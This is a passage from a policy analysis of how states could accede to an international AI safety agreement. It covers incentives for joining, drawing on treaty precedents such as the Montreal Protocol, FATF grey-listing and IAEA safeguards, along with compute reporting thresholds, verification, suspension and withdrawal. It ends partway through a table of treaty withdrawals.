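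Scher and colleagues propose that each state register its larger chip clusters within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and update the register at least every 90 days. Kestria could update its register every 90 days too, but it would need its own deadline for the first register, because the original deadline may have passed years before Kestria applied to join.

| Item in the file | What Kestria provides | How members can check it |
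|---|---|---|
| Application | A letter from an authorised minister that names the status Kestria wants | Confirm the minister's authority |
| Treaty version | The text and dated annexes that Kestria is ready to accept | Compare them with the versions in force |
| Computing facilities | Number of chips, power supply, owners and planned expansions | Satellite images, sales records and a visit |
| Developers and customers | Companies that train models above the threshold, including foreign ones that rent capacity | Compare with reports from the companies' home states |
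| Legal powers | Laws that let officials demand incident reports, enter a facility and stop a training run | Read the laws and ask which office has used them |
| Incidents | Serious incidents in the past two years and the date of each warning | Ask the affected states |
| Contact point | Names, languages and hours of the responsible office | Send test messages at night and on holidays |
| Security | Rules for storing other members' confidential reports | Have specialists inspect the office |
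| Missing laws and staff | What Kestria can't do yet, with a completion date for each duty | Review progress every six months |
| Help | Training and equipment that Kestria needs, with their cost | Agree in writing who will pay |
| Domestic approval | The parliamentary votes and new laws that ratification requires, with expected dates | Compare with Kestria's constitution |

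## Giving states reasons to join, and dealing with those that stay out

Kestria will prepare an accession file only if its government expects membership to be worth the effort. Membership may not be worth it, because the main benefit of an AI agreement also reaches states that never join. If the twelve parties prevent a dangerous training run, Kestria is as safe as they are, even though it has admitted no inspectors. Economists call such a state a free rider.

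### Why staying out can pay

Suppose each state that joins makes every state, including itself, better off by 1 point, but loses 5 points by carrying out its duties. If all thirteen states join, each gains 13 points, loses 5 and ends up with 8. If only Kestria stays out, it gains 12 points and loses none. Each of the other twelve could make the same calculation, and if they all stayed out too, there would be no agreement and every state would end up with 0.

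The members can change Kestria's choice by reserving some benefits for participants or by imposing costs on outsiders.

| What the members do | Kestria's result if it joins | Kestria's result if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 12 |
| Give participants an extra benefit worth 5 | 13 | 12 |
| Impose a cost of 5 on outsiders | 8 | 7 |
| Give a benefit worth 3 and impose a cost of 2 | 11 | 10 |

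Any combination of benefit and penalty worth more than 4 points makes joining the better choice for Kestria. Kestria would much prefer the benefit, but someone has to pay for it. A penalty costs money too, even if it looks cheaper, because a country that stops selling chips to Kestria loses a customer.

The strength of a penalty depends on how many states impose it. If each member closes its market to outsiders, and Kestria loses half a point for each closed market, it loses 4 points when there are eight members and is indifferent between joining and staying out. A ninth member makes joining worthwhile. A small group therefore has little influence over outsiders, while a large one may attract nearly every state. Departures can also lead to more departures, because once fewer than nine members remain, each would do better by leaving.

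### The trade ban in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its negotiators worried that production would move to countries outside the agreement, much as AI developers might move to Kestria.

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with states that stayed out. From 1990, parties could not import the main controlled chemicals from a state outside the protocol, and from 1993 they could not export to one. They also stopped importing products that contained the chemicals, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that stayed out could still make CFCs, but it would gradually lose its foreign suppliers and customers.

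Under paragraph 8 of the same article, the parties can exempt a state that has not joined from the ban if their meeting finds that it fully complies with the control measures and has submitted its data. They applied this exception to Colombia in 1992, and Colombia joined the following year. The exception makes trade depend on what a state does about the chemicals, even if it has not joined.

Developing countries also got easier terms. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year could delay the controls by ten years. In 1990, the parties agreed to create a fund, paid for by richer countries, that would cover the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. They set its first budget at $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

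About two dozen countries signed the protocol on its first day in 1987, and every UN member had joined by 2009. Scott Barrett, whose work on public goods informed the choice of baseline duties, attributes much of this growth to the trade ban in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He argues that the ban removed the advantage of staying out, and that the threat to impose it was credible because doing so protected members' own industries. South Korea, which exported cars and electrical goods, is a common example of a country that the ban helped persuade to join.

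The ban's effect is hard to separate from other causes. The timing of China's and India's entry suggests that the fund mattered at least as much to them. Companies were also developing substitutes, which made the duties cheaper to meet every year. The United States had little reason to free ride, since its environmental agency estimated that the controls' benefits to the country were more than a hundred times their cost. An AI agreement would probably bring less benefit relative to its cost, so copying Article 4 alone might achieve much less.

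### Chemicals that outsiders cannot buy

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, limits trade according to how dangerous a chemical is and how much ordinary industry needs it. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules.

| Schedule | Examples | Trade with states outside the convention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nerve agents such as sarin, with almost no civilian use | Banned from the start |
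| 2 | Ingredients for weapons with limited civilian uses, such as thiodiglycol | Banned since April 2000, after a three-year transition |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, such as phosgene | Exports allowed if the buyer's government certifies peaceful use and no resale |

This design does not apply the harshest rule to chemicals that a poor country needs for dyes or plastics. It also gave companies a reason to support the treaty. The American chemical industry warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, and the Senate approved ratification five days before the convention took effect. The industry's support was useful, though other arguments also influenced the senators.

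In early 2025, the convention had 193 parties, while Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside. Egypt links its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons, and North Korea probably values its chemical weapons more than trade in these ingredients. Restrictions of this size can persuade an undecided government but are unlikely to change the mind of one that thinks its security is at stake. They can also hurt people who have no choice. Taiwan cannot join, and the convention has no exception like the one in the Montreal Protocol.

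### A list that banks read

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, yet more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its rules, most of them through nine regional bodies. The rules are recommendations, so parliaments don't have to ratify them.

Officials from other countries review each jurisdiction's laws and how well its authorities apply them. If they find serious weaknesses, the jurisdiction usually has about a year to make progress. After that, the FATF may put it on a public "grey list" and agree a plan of reforms with its government. Banks elsewhere then tend to ask more questions about transfers to and from the country, and some stop doing business there. The FATF has placed Iran, North Korea and Myanmar on a much shorter "black list".

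In the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. They estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was on the grey list. If Kestria's economy produced $20 billion a year, its inflows would fall by about $1.5 billion.

A country on the list often has other problems that worry investors, so a simple comparison would overstate the list's effect. Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to choose which of many economic and political variables to control for. This reduces the problem, but it cannot account for something nobody measured, such as a rumour about a failing bank. An earlier study by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017), which looked at international bank lending, found no general effect from the lists.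 The 7.6% figure is therefore better read as a sign that listing can be very costly than as a forecast for any particular country.

The FATF can influence so many outsiders because most countries need access to banks in its members' financial centres. An AI organisation would have to ask chip sellers, cloud companies and insurers to play the banks' role. They might respond quickly to a warning that Kestria doesn't supervise its data centres. However, most jurisdictions that follow the FATF's rules have no seat of their own in the body that writes them. Members such as Türkiye and South Africa have been on the grey list too, which makes the system somewhat fairer, but a government that had no part in writing the rules will still resent the penalty.

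### A climate club with tariffs

The economist William Nordhaus modelled a much blunter penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). He divided the world into 15 regions. Those that joined a club had to charge a common minimum price for emitting carbon dioxide, and they put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. He tried carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton, and tariffs from zero to 10%.

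With no tariff, no club survived, because each region did better by leaving. With tariffs of a few percent, all or nearly all regions joined at the two lower prices. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5% to work well. At $100, even a 10% tariff attracted too few regions, because cutting emissions cost more than losing trade. The same should hold for AI, where an incentive big enough to get states to agree to a compute register may be far too small to get them to agree to inspections.

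Several assumptions make the model work:

- Outsiders do not retaliate with tariffs of their own.
- Members gain from the tariffs, because outsiders lower their prices to keep selling, so members want to impose them.
- Trade law permits the tariffs, which Nordhaus admits would require governments to change it.
- Governments care only about their national economic interest.
- There is only one club.

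Retaliation would be the biggest problem in practice. If Kestria's allies answered a tariff with their own, members would lose some of the gains that made them willing to punish anyone. The last assumption, that there is only one group to join, already fails for AI because several groups are recruiting members. Nordhaus's result is still useful because it shows that a small penalty can support a large group, provided that members' obligations are light enough.

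### What AI proposals would trade for commitments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the most developed certification scheme, in which an International AI Organization would certify countries and leave each government to regulate its own companies. A country would qualify by adopting common standards and showing that it can enforce them. In one version, the country would license training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

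Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips and models to them. The import rule may put more pressure on Kestria than the export rule. Kestria sells little AI of its own, but the foreign companies that rent its data centres want to sell in large markets. If a model trained in Kestria could not enter those markets, the companies would have to move or press Kestria's government to seek certification.

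An ordinary trade penalty creates a second free-rider problem, because each member would like the others to stop trading with Kestria while it keeps trading itself. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept buying from Kestria could lose its own certificate. They concede that this version is harder to launch and more fragile. If a very large market left, other countries might leave too, as happens in the points example when membership falls below nine.

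Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could start by agreeing on standards and let their trade policies attract the rest. The organisation would monitor companies for governments that lack expert regulators, but those governments would keep the power to punish the companies. This would help Kestria a great deal, since it could qualify without first building a national AI institute.

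However, tracing AI through a supply chain would be very difficult. A company could train a model in Kestria, adjust it in Norway and use it to design a car part that contains no software. The Montreal parties faced a similar problem with goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as electronic circuits cleaned with CFCs. In 1993, they decided that banning such goods was not feasible. An AI agreement should probably start with products that let customers use a model directly, such as chatbots and cloud services, because their sellers can at least name the model.

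Open-weight models weaken the import rule further, because their developers may not need to sell anything and people can download the models without going through customs.

#### Chips

Chips are easier to control than software because few companies can make the best ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which participating countries would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries whose oversight an international agency had approved. A country that lost approval could regain it by correcting the problem. The necessary suppliers are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a few governments could implement the rule. But if the twelve include none of these suppliers, they have no chips to withhold.

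Belfield argues that a country cannot escape the rule for long by stockpiling chips, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. That is true for a company trying to lead the field, but the chips Kestria already owns could still be a safety concern, because more efficient training would let developers use them to build steadily more capable models.

Future chips might need regular electronic approval from another party to keep working. Belfield describes this as a way to discourage smuggling. It would also let members withdraw hardware as a benefit, which they cannot do with ordinary chips. But few governments would want to run hospitals and banks on machines that foreigners can switch off, so many might choose weaker chips without this feature.

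The draft by Scher and colleagues uses much the same incentive for a far stricter treaty. Parties would refuse sales of AI chips to states outside the treaty unless there was a good reason to allow them, but would normally allow sales to each other. They would be less willing to allow sales of chipmaking equipment, even to each other, because a state could join, build its own factories and then leave. States outside the treaty could still rent chips in a party's monitored data centres, although the parties could later end that too.

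The draft also provides for economic sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a project that is developing superintelligence. These measures go well beyond incentives to join. They may be defensible against a state building something that could kill people everywhere, but using them against a state that merely refuses to sign would make the whole agreement look like a threat.

#### Access

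Stauffacher proposes negotiating binding rules and access to AI as one package, and wants the help to be funded and to arrive early. Many developing countries think the nuclear powers never fully delivered the peaceful technology they promised.

Much of this help could be fairly cheap. Most countries do not need to train a frontier model, because they could get much of the value by adapting an open one to local languages, farming or health care. Neighbouring countries could share a computing centre that none could afford alone. Governments could also fund open models that anyone can use, as Switzerland did with Apertus, which two of its universities developed. The main difficulty is that donated hardware is useless without reliable power, internet connections and engineers, so the total cost may be much higher than the price of the chips.

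Open models are a weak incentive to join because outsiders can download them too, but members can reserve engineers, training and computing time for participants. Wide access also carries a safety risk, because a shared computing centre gives more people the means to train or misuse a model. The centre should be on the host country's compute register from the day it opens.

Scholefield and colleagues suggest joint research as another possible incentive. They also cite a finding that treaties have worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement. This supports the certification scheme to some extent, but governments may also find it easier to agree on enforceable rules in areas where cooperation already benefits them.

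### The objection that this is a cartel

If a few wealthy suppliers refuse to sell chips to a government, it may see them as a group of companies and states protecting their lead. Belfield accepts that critics could call his plan unfair for allowing the technology to some and not others. He also expects large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their purchases.

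He replies that export controls exist anyway. Under his agreement, a country would at least know what it had to do to get the chips, whereas a rival targeted by export controls has no such way to qualify. This is a reasonable defence if the suppliers really would sell to a rival that met the conditions. If the United States would still refuse China for military reasons, it should say so in advance, because a promise of access that nobody intends to keep would discredit the agreement with everyone else.

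Members can reduce the problem by accepting the same checks they demand of buyers. Buyers should have seats on the body that judges them. The conditions for buying should be as public as those for admission, and refusals should be as specific. Most importantly, the agreement needs an equivalent of Montreal's paragraph 8. If Kestria regulates its data centres as well as a member does but stays out for political reasons, it should be able to buy on the same terms as members.

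An exception like this could reduce membership, but probably not by much. Under the Montreal Protocol, a state that complied without joining had all the important duties but no vote and no claim on the fund, so most governments in that position would rather join.

### The objection that this breaks trade law

WTO rules generally stop members from banning one another's goods or treating one country's goods worse than another's. Trager and colleagues think AI restrictions could be lawful because the rules contain exceptions for protecting life and health and for essential security. They expect a restriction to face a "necessity test", which asks:

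- how important the aim is;
- how much the measure contributes to it;
- how much it restricts trade;
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

Preventing a catastrophe would easily count as important. But if Kestria would accept inspectors in return for chips, a complete ban is difficult to justify, because selling with inspections restricts trade less. A ban on every product that involved AI would be even harder to justify, since most of those products have no connection with dangerous training.

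A WTO case about shrimp shows what the twelve should avoid. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim of the ban but ruled against the way the United States had applied it. The United States had demanded that other countries use essentially the same methods as its own, and had negotiated seriously with some but not with others. It made the rule more flexible and offered wider negotiations, and in 2001 the Appellate Body accepted the revised version. An AI agreement should likewise accept different laws that achieve the same result, and offer Kestria the same terms as everyone else.

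The security exception might not protect a trade ban. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel decided that it could review a government's use of the exception, and that the part about international relations applies only in a war or a comparable emergency. The United States rejects such reviews. Since December 2019, the Appellate Body has lacked enough judges to hear appeals, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing. Members could probably keep an unlawful ban in place for years, but other states could then use the same excuse against them. No state has brought a WTO case against the Montreal trade ban, which suggests that a widely accepted agreement with a fair exception is reasonably safe from challenge.

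### When another group offers easier terms

Kestria could also join a rival group instead. Suppose the twelve offer chips and model access worth 10 points to Kestria, but require duties that take away 6 points. A rival group offers training and technology worth 6 points and requires duties that take away only 1. Kestria would gain 4 points by joining the twelve and 5 by joining the rival, even though the twelve have better technology. WAICO, which asks for almost no duties on AI, could become such a rival.

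The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out that none of Waico's first 29 signatories belongs to the G7 or the EU, but warns against dismissing its founding as merely symbolic. An organisation with no power over countries can still influence how they use AI if they rely on its training and technology. China can also offer its open-weight models to countries that the twelve turn away. It is less able to supply substitutes for advanced chips, though Scher and colleagues note that it already makes some capable ones.

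The twelve could forbid members from joining a rival group. This would force many governments to choose, and several might choose the group with fewer requirements. It would also penalise states for accepting harmless language courses or medical software. A narrower rule would let Kestria belong to both groups but forbid it from passing on restricted chips, model weights or members' confidential reports. In the example, Kestria could then gain 9 points from taking both offers, as long as the duties attached to them did not conflict.

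Competition may help the recipients, who can ask both groups for better training and cheaper access. It becomes dangerous if the groups compete by lowering their safety duties. They could prevent this by adopting an identically worded baseline, so that a country would have to accept the same four duties whichever group it turned to. Neither group would have to recognise the other's leadership, and the duties are light enough that China and the United States might both accept them.

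### Which benefits should follow from the baseline

States that accept the baseline should receive benefits that are cheap to provide and help them carry out their duties. Members should reserve the most valuable technology for states that have shown they can control it.

| Benefit | What a state must do to receive it |
|---|---|
| Incident warnings, training, and help with the contact point, the register and adapting open models | Accept the baseline |
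| Remote access to powerful models and computing time | Keep the baseline promises for a year and accept the intermediate status |
| Large sales of advanced chips and certified market entry | Meet the same verified standards as a member with similar facilities |
| A vote, joint research, confidential test results and a share of the largest fund | Become a full member |

The third row is deliberately open to non-members. A member that hides a data centre is more dangerous than a non-member that lets inspectors in, so access to chips should depend on what a state does with them. Supplying chip factories and chipmaking equipment calls for even more caution, because a state that had them could make its own chips after it stopped complying.

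The twelve should not punish a state just for declining the baseline. Kestria would lose training and other help, which may be enough to persuade it, since the four duties require so little. Members should still warn it when an attack threatens its hospitals, because withholding the warning would endanger patients who had no say in the decision. If developers start using Kestria for dangerous AI training, the twelve can stop selling it chips and refuse the models trained there. Those measures affect the people responsible much more directly than a tariff on everything Kestria exports.

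## Checking compliance, changing a state's level and handling withdrawal

If the members sell chips only to states that control them well, they need a way to find out which states do. Kestria does not want foreign inspectors, and the United States and China are wary of them too. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with similar reluctance since the 1960s by inspecting different states on different terms.

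### Four kinds of nuclear inspection

The agency's first inspection rules, from 1961, covered only small reactors, according to a tutorial by NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear risks. By 1968, its board had extended them to large reactors and to plants that make or reprocess fuel. An agreement under these rules is "item-specific", meaning inspectors check only the facilities and material on an agreed list. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), have such agreements.

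In 1970, the IAEA's board approved the comprehensive safeguards agreement for the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states. A state with this agreement declares all its nuclear material in peaceful use, and inspectors check that none has gone missing. The five nuclear-weapon states don't have to accept inspections, but each has made a "voluntary offer" of civilian facilities, and the agency chooses some of them to inspect.

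Inspectors who look only at declared material can miss a secret programme. Iraq had a comprehensive agreement, yet after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found it had been working on a bomb at undeclared sites. The board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to any of the other agreements. It gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places, usually at a day's notice.

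| Agreement | Which states have it | What inspectors can check | Number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT | All nuclear material in peaceful use | 185 |
| Item-specific | India, Israel and Pakistan | Listed facilities and material | 3 |
| Voluntary offer | The five nuclear-weapon states | Facilities the agency selects from each state's offer | 5 |
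| Additional Protocol | States with any of the other agreements | More information and more places, to look for undeclared activity | 146 |

The figures here start from the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), which counts 191 states with safeguards agreements and 144 with Additional Protocols in June 2025. Guinea and Somalia each brought an agreement and a protocol into force in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*. The 185 states appear to include North Korea, where the agency has had no inspectors since 2009. Equatorial Guinea seems to be the only NPT party still without an agreement.

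A state can accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) without joining it. In May 2024, Andorra had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol but was not a member, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Membership, Safeguards Agreements, and Additional Protocols* (2021, since updated). An AI agreement could separate inspections from membership in the same way.

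The agency also limits its conclusions to what its inspectors could see. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. For another 61, it reached that conclusion only for declared material. Its conclusions about India, Israel and Pakistan covered only the listed items. The twelve parties should limit their conclusions in the same way, because finding no violations at one data centre in Kestria would not show what happens in the others.

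Item-specific inspections might still suit Kestria, which could admit inspectors to one new data centre in return for the chips inside it. Voluntary offers might suit the United States and China, which could each open a data centre of their choice without exposing their companies' most valuable models. This would give the other members little assurance about the remaining sites, but it would let inspectors practise and make it harder for small states to complain that only weak states have to accept inspections.

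Even under a comprehensive agreement, a state may take nuclear material out of inspection for a military use that the NPT does not ban, such as submarine fuel. Australia is discussing arrangements with the agency for its planned nuclear-powered submarines, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Governments will probably want to keep inspectors out of their military data centres too. An AI agreement could allow this but still require governments to declare how many chips those sites contain. Otherwise, a government could avoid every limit by placing a data centre under military control.

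### A light status that lasted too long

Most states have little or no nuclear material, and the agency would waste its inspectors' time by sending them there. Since 1974, such states have been able to add a small quantities protocol to their comprehensive agreement. To qualify, a state must have no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor, and no more than:

- 1 kilogram of plutonium, enriched uranium and similar material;
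- 10 tonnes of natural uranium;
- 20 tonnes of depleted uranium;
- 20 tonnes of thorium.

The original protocol suspended most of the agreement's detailed rules. The state did not have to send the agency a first report on all its nuclear material, and the agency had no right to inspect. The state still had to keep its own accounts and tell the agency when it was about to exceed the limits.

The protocol would end automatically if the state exceeded the limits or put nuclear material into a facility. But a government could build a whole reactor before that happened, and it had to notify the agency only about six months before the fuel arrived. Inspectors also could not check whether a state still qualified, so the agency had to rely on what the state told it.

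In 2005, the agency's board decided that the protocol was a weakness in the system and tightened the standard text. States that have or plan a nuclear facility no longer qualify for the protocol. The others must send the first report, accept inspections and notify the agency as soon as they decide to build a facility.

The board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one, because each had to agree to the change. By June 2025, almost twenty years after the decision, 86 states had the revised protocol in operation and 13 still had the original. The agency no longer draws any conclusion about these 13, but that seems to have put little pressure on most of them.

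Saudi Arabia shows why the delay mattered. It signed the original protocol in June 2005, three months before the board's decision, and the protocol took effect in 2009. In 2018, while it was building a small research reactor in Riyadh, its crown prince said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. The reactor was far too small to produce useful amounts of bomb material, and nobody has shown that Saudi Arabia broke any rule. But a country with nuclear ambitions was under the same light oversight as small island states, and the agency could only ask it to give up the protocol. Saudi Arabia announced in 2023 that it would do so, and rescinded the protocol at the end of 2024.

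A light status for AI should therefore end when construction of a large data centre begins, which outsiders can see, rather than when the chips are already running. Kestria should accept the full reporting duties at the start, and the light form should only postpone some of them. The postponed duties would then apply as soon as Kestria outgrew the form, without the members needing its consent when it had the most to hide. The form should expire every three years, so that a state that wants to keep it has to sign the current version.

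### The chip and training limits in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the strictest published reporting rules. It would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

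The chip limit makes sense together with the training limits. The table shows how long different numbers of H100s, running at half their peak speed, would take to reach those limits.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years |
| 100 | 2 days | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 2 days |

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips would need four years to do the amount of training the ban prohibits, while a facility with 10,000 could do it in a weekend. A developer could train faster by linking several small groups of chips, though training over slow connections is harder.

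These limits are very low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Anyone can already download both models, yet the ban would cover new ones trained with a quarter as much compute. They chose cautious limits because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and because better methods let developers do more with the same compute. A government that doubts the danger will mainly see that it has to give up useful models.

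Other proposals set the threshold for a ban much higher. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would forbid only runs above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but a joint international laboratory would do all the work above 10²³ FLOP. Researchers' suggestions for how often to revise such limits range from once a year to every couple of months. A small ministry could not change its forms every two months, so the limits that decide who has to report should change less often than the limits on training.

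The 16-chip rule is also unsuitable for a baseline, because Kestria would have to search its universities and hospitals for small groups of chips. A threshold of about 1,000 advanced chips, which Trager, Harack and colleagues suggested for licensing data centres, would leave most poor states with nothing to list.

### What adherents would report, and to whom

Adherents are states that have accepted the baseline without becoming full members. Each adherent's reports should depend on the chips it hosts. The thresholds below are only examples.

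| Largest site in the state | What the state reports | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 advanced chips | A one-page form each year, confirming that no larger site exists and that construction of none has begun | The register's staff, using exporters' sales records |
| 1,000 to 25,000 chips | The location, operator, number of chips, power supply and planned expansion of each large site, every 90 days | The register's staff and other states, using sales records, electricity data and satellite images |
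| More than 25,000 chips, in use or under construction | The same, with the main customers and a plan for hiring people who can supervise training | The same, with visits if the state agreed to them in return for chips |

A site's electricity use provides a simple check on how many chips it holds. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts once its server and cooling are included. If Kestria's register lists 5,000 of them at a site, they should need about 7 megawatts. If the site draws 30 megawatts, the other 23 could power about 16,000 more chips. There may be a good explanation, such as ordinary servers in the same building, so a gap like this is a reason to ask Kestria about the site but not enough to accuse it of hiding chips.

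The register could not support an inspection system like the nuclear one. In 2023, the IAEA's inspectors spent over 14,000 days at nuclear sites, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The agency must choose carefully where to send them, so it estimates how long a state would need to acquire material for a bomb and groups the possible routes into those that take up to two years, two to five years, or more than five. Inspectors visit more often where a route is short or the material is especially dangerous. The agency says this allows it to "differentiate between States without discrimination", since the same method applies to every state.

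The register's staff could use the number of chips in the same way, and put almost all their questions to states with thousands of chips. Kestria's government could also more easily explain the extra attention to people at home, because the reason would be its data centres and not its politics.

A government will report more if it trusts the staff who handle its reports to keep the details private. A rulebook reprinted by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) forbids the IAEA to pass on what it learns through safeguards, except to its board and to staff who need it for their work. The board can publish summary lists, but anything more requires the consent of all the states directly concerned. An AI register could likewise publish national totals and keep locations and customers confidential. But outside researchers, who might notice things that officials miss or prefer not to mention,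 could not check the staff's work.

### What others can verify without inspectors

Scher and colleagues would use intelligence, whistleblowers, and sales and power records to find chips without visits. But they expect that inspectors will at first need continuous physical access to check how the chips are used. They hope that tamper-resistant features built into the chips will later reduce the number of inspections.

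*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six fairly independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Kestria might find a sealed device easier to accept than a resident inspector, though someone would still have to install it and check nobody had opened it. Much of this technology does not exist yet, or nobody has tested it against a government that wants to cheat.

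Public documents also provide some evidence of how prepared a state is. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, used only public information to examine how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Most had institutions in place but were weaker in verification and compliance. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. A review like this can show Kestria that it lacks a reporting law, but it can't show whether companies obey one.

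The conference's report also calls for countries to coordinate verification so that others can check whether they are keeping their safety commitments. Its contributors include people from Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, although it does not represent any company's or government's position. China's government has not accepted inspections, but the subject is evidently open to discussion there.

For now, the twelve could probably check a register without entering Kestria, but they probably couldn't check compliance with a training limit that way. If they ask adherents to promise to keep to such a limit, they should not assume that the promise is being kept.

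### Moving up, suspension and moving down

A state's level should change when its data centres or its conduct change, and as few changes of level as possible should depend on a political decision.

| Change | What causes it | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to fuller reporting | Construction begins on a site above a threshold | Nobody, as it is automatic | The state files the fuller register within 60 days |
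| Up to full membership | The state applies | The members, under the admission procedure | The state gets a vote and the duties that match its facilities |
| Warning | A late report or an unanswered question | The register's staff | The state has 60 days to put it right |
| Suspension | A hidden site, a false register or an ignored warning | Two-thirds of the members | The state loses the benefits listed for that breach |
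| Down to lighter reporting | A year without a large site, with all its chips accounted for | The register's staff, subject to appeal | The state returns to the one-page form |
| Down from full membership | The member gives notice | That member | The state keeps its baseline duties |

Suspension needs its own rule because the default in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is slow. After a serious breach, the other parties must all agree before they can suspend the treaty for the offender, although a party particularly affected by the breach can suspend it between itself and the offender without that agreement. The two-thirds vote that can end Kestria's intermediate status should therefore cover suspension too. The vote may still take weeks, so a state that supplies remote computing should be able to cut it off for up to 30 days while the members decide.

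Suspension should affect a state's benefits but not its duties. When the Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023, it told Russia to keep following the rules and paying its contributions. If a breach released Kestria from its reporting duties, a government that wanted to hide a data centre could end its duty to report by failing to report.

Harsh measures can also lead a state to withdraw. In 1994, the IAEA's board suspended most technical cooperation with North Korea after finding that it had broken its safeguards agreement, and North Korea then left the agency, according to Wikipedia's *Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. The agency maintained that the safeguards agreement still applied because it depended on the NPT, not on IAEA membership. An AI agreement should likewise keep reporting duties independent of membership, so that they still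 apply to a state that leaves.

Moving a state down a level deserves more caution than moving it up, because chips are easy to ship. If Kestria closes a site with 20,000 chips, the members need to know who received the chips before they agree to the one-page form. Otherwise Kestria could spread the chips over many small buildings and qualify for lighter reporting with the same computing power.

#### When a state suspends the checks itself

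On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States attacked them on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The agency maintains that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

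Iran disagrees. In February 2026 it told the agency that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). In a later reply published by Tabnak, an Iranian news site, it argued that the agreement has no provisions for wartime. Iran has a point about this gap, but a state that has just lost a compliance vote has an obvious interest in making the argument.

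By November 2026, the agency had received no information about the condition of Iran's declared facilities and material, except for the Bushehr power plant. It could not say where the highly enriched uranium was, according to the text of its report published by Tabnak. This does not prove that Iran has diverted any of it, but after so long a gap, inspectors would have to reconstruct what had happened, not just resume their checks.

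Governments may come to regard large data centres as military targets too. An AI treaty should therefore state which duties continue during an attack. It could let a state delay visits while a site is unsafe, but require a short written report within 30 days and, where possible, a full count of the chips before anyone moves them. A government under attack will have more urgent priorities, but an agreed minimum would at least prevent a long dispute over whether any duty remained.

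### Four withdrawals

A state that dislikes the checks can also leave. Most treaties allow this after a notice period, and the state remains bound until the period ends.

| Withdrawal | Notice required | What happened | Which related duties remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea from the NPT | Three months, with reasons, to all parties and the UN Security Council | Gave notice in March 1993, suspended it in June and revived it in January 2003 | Binding Security Council resolutions, from 2006 |
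| Canada from the Kyoto Protocol | One year | Gave notice on 15 December 2011 and left a year later | The UN climate convention, including yearly emissions reports |
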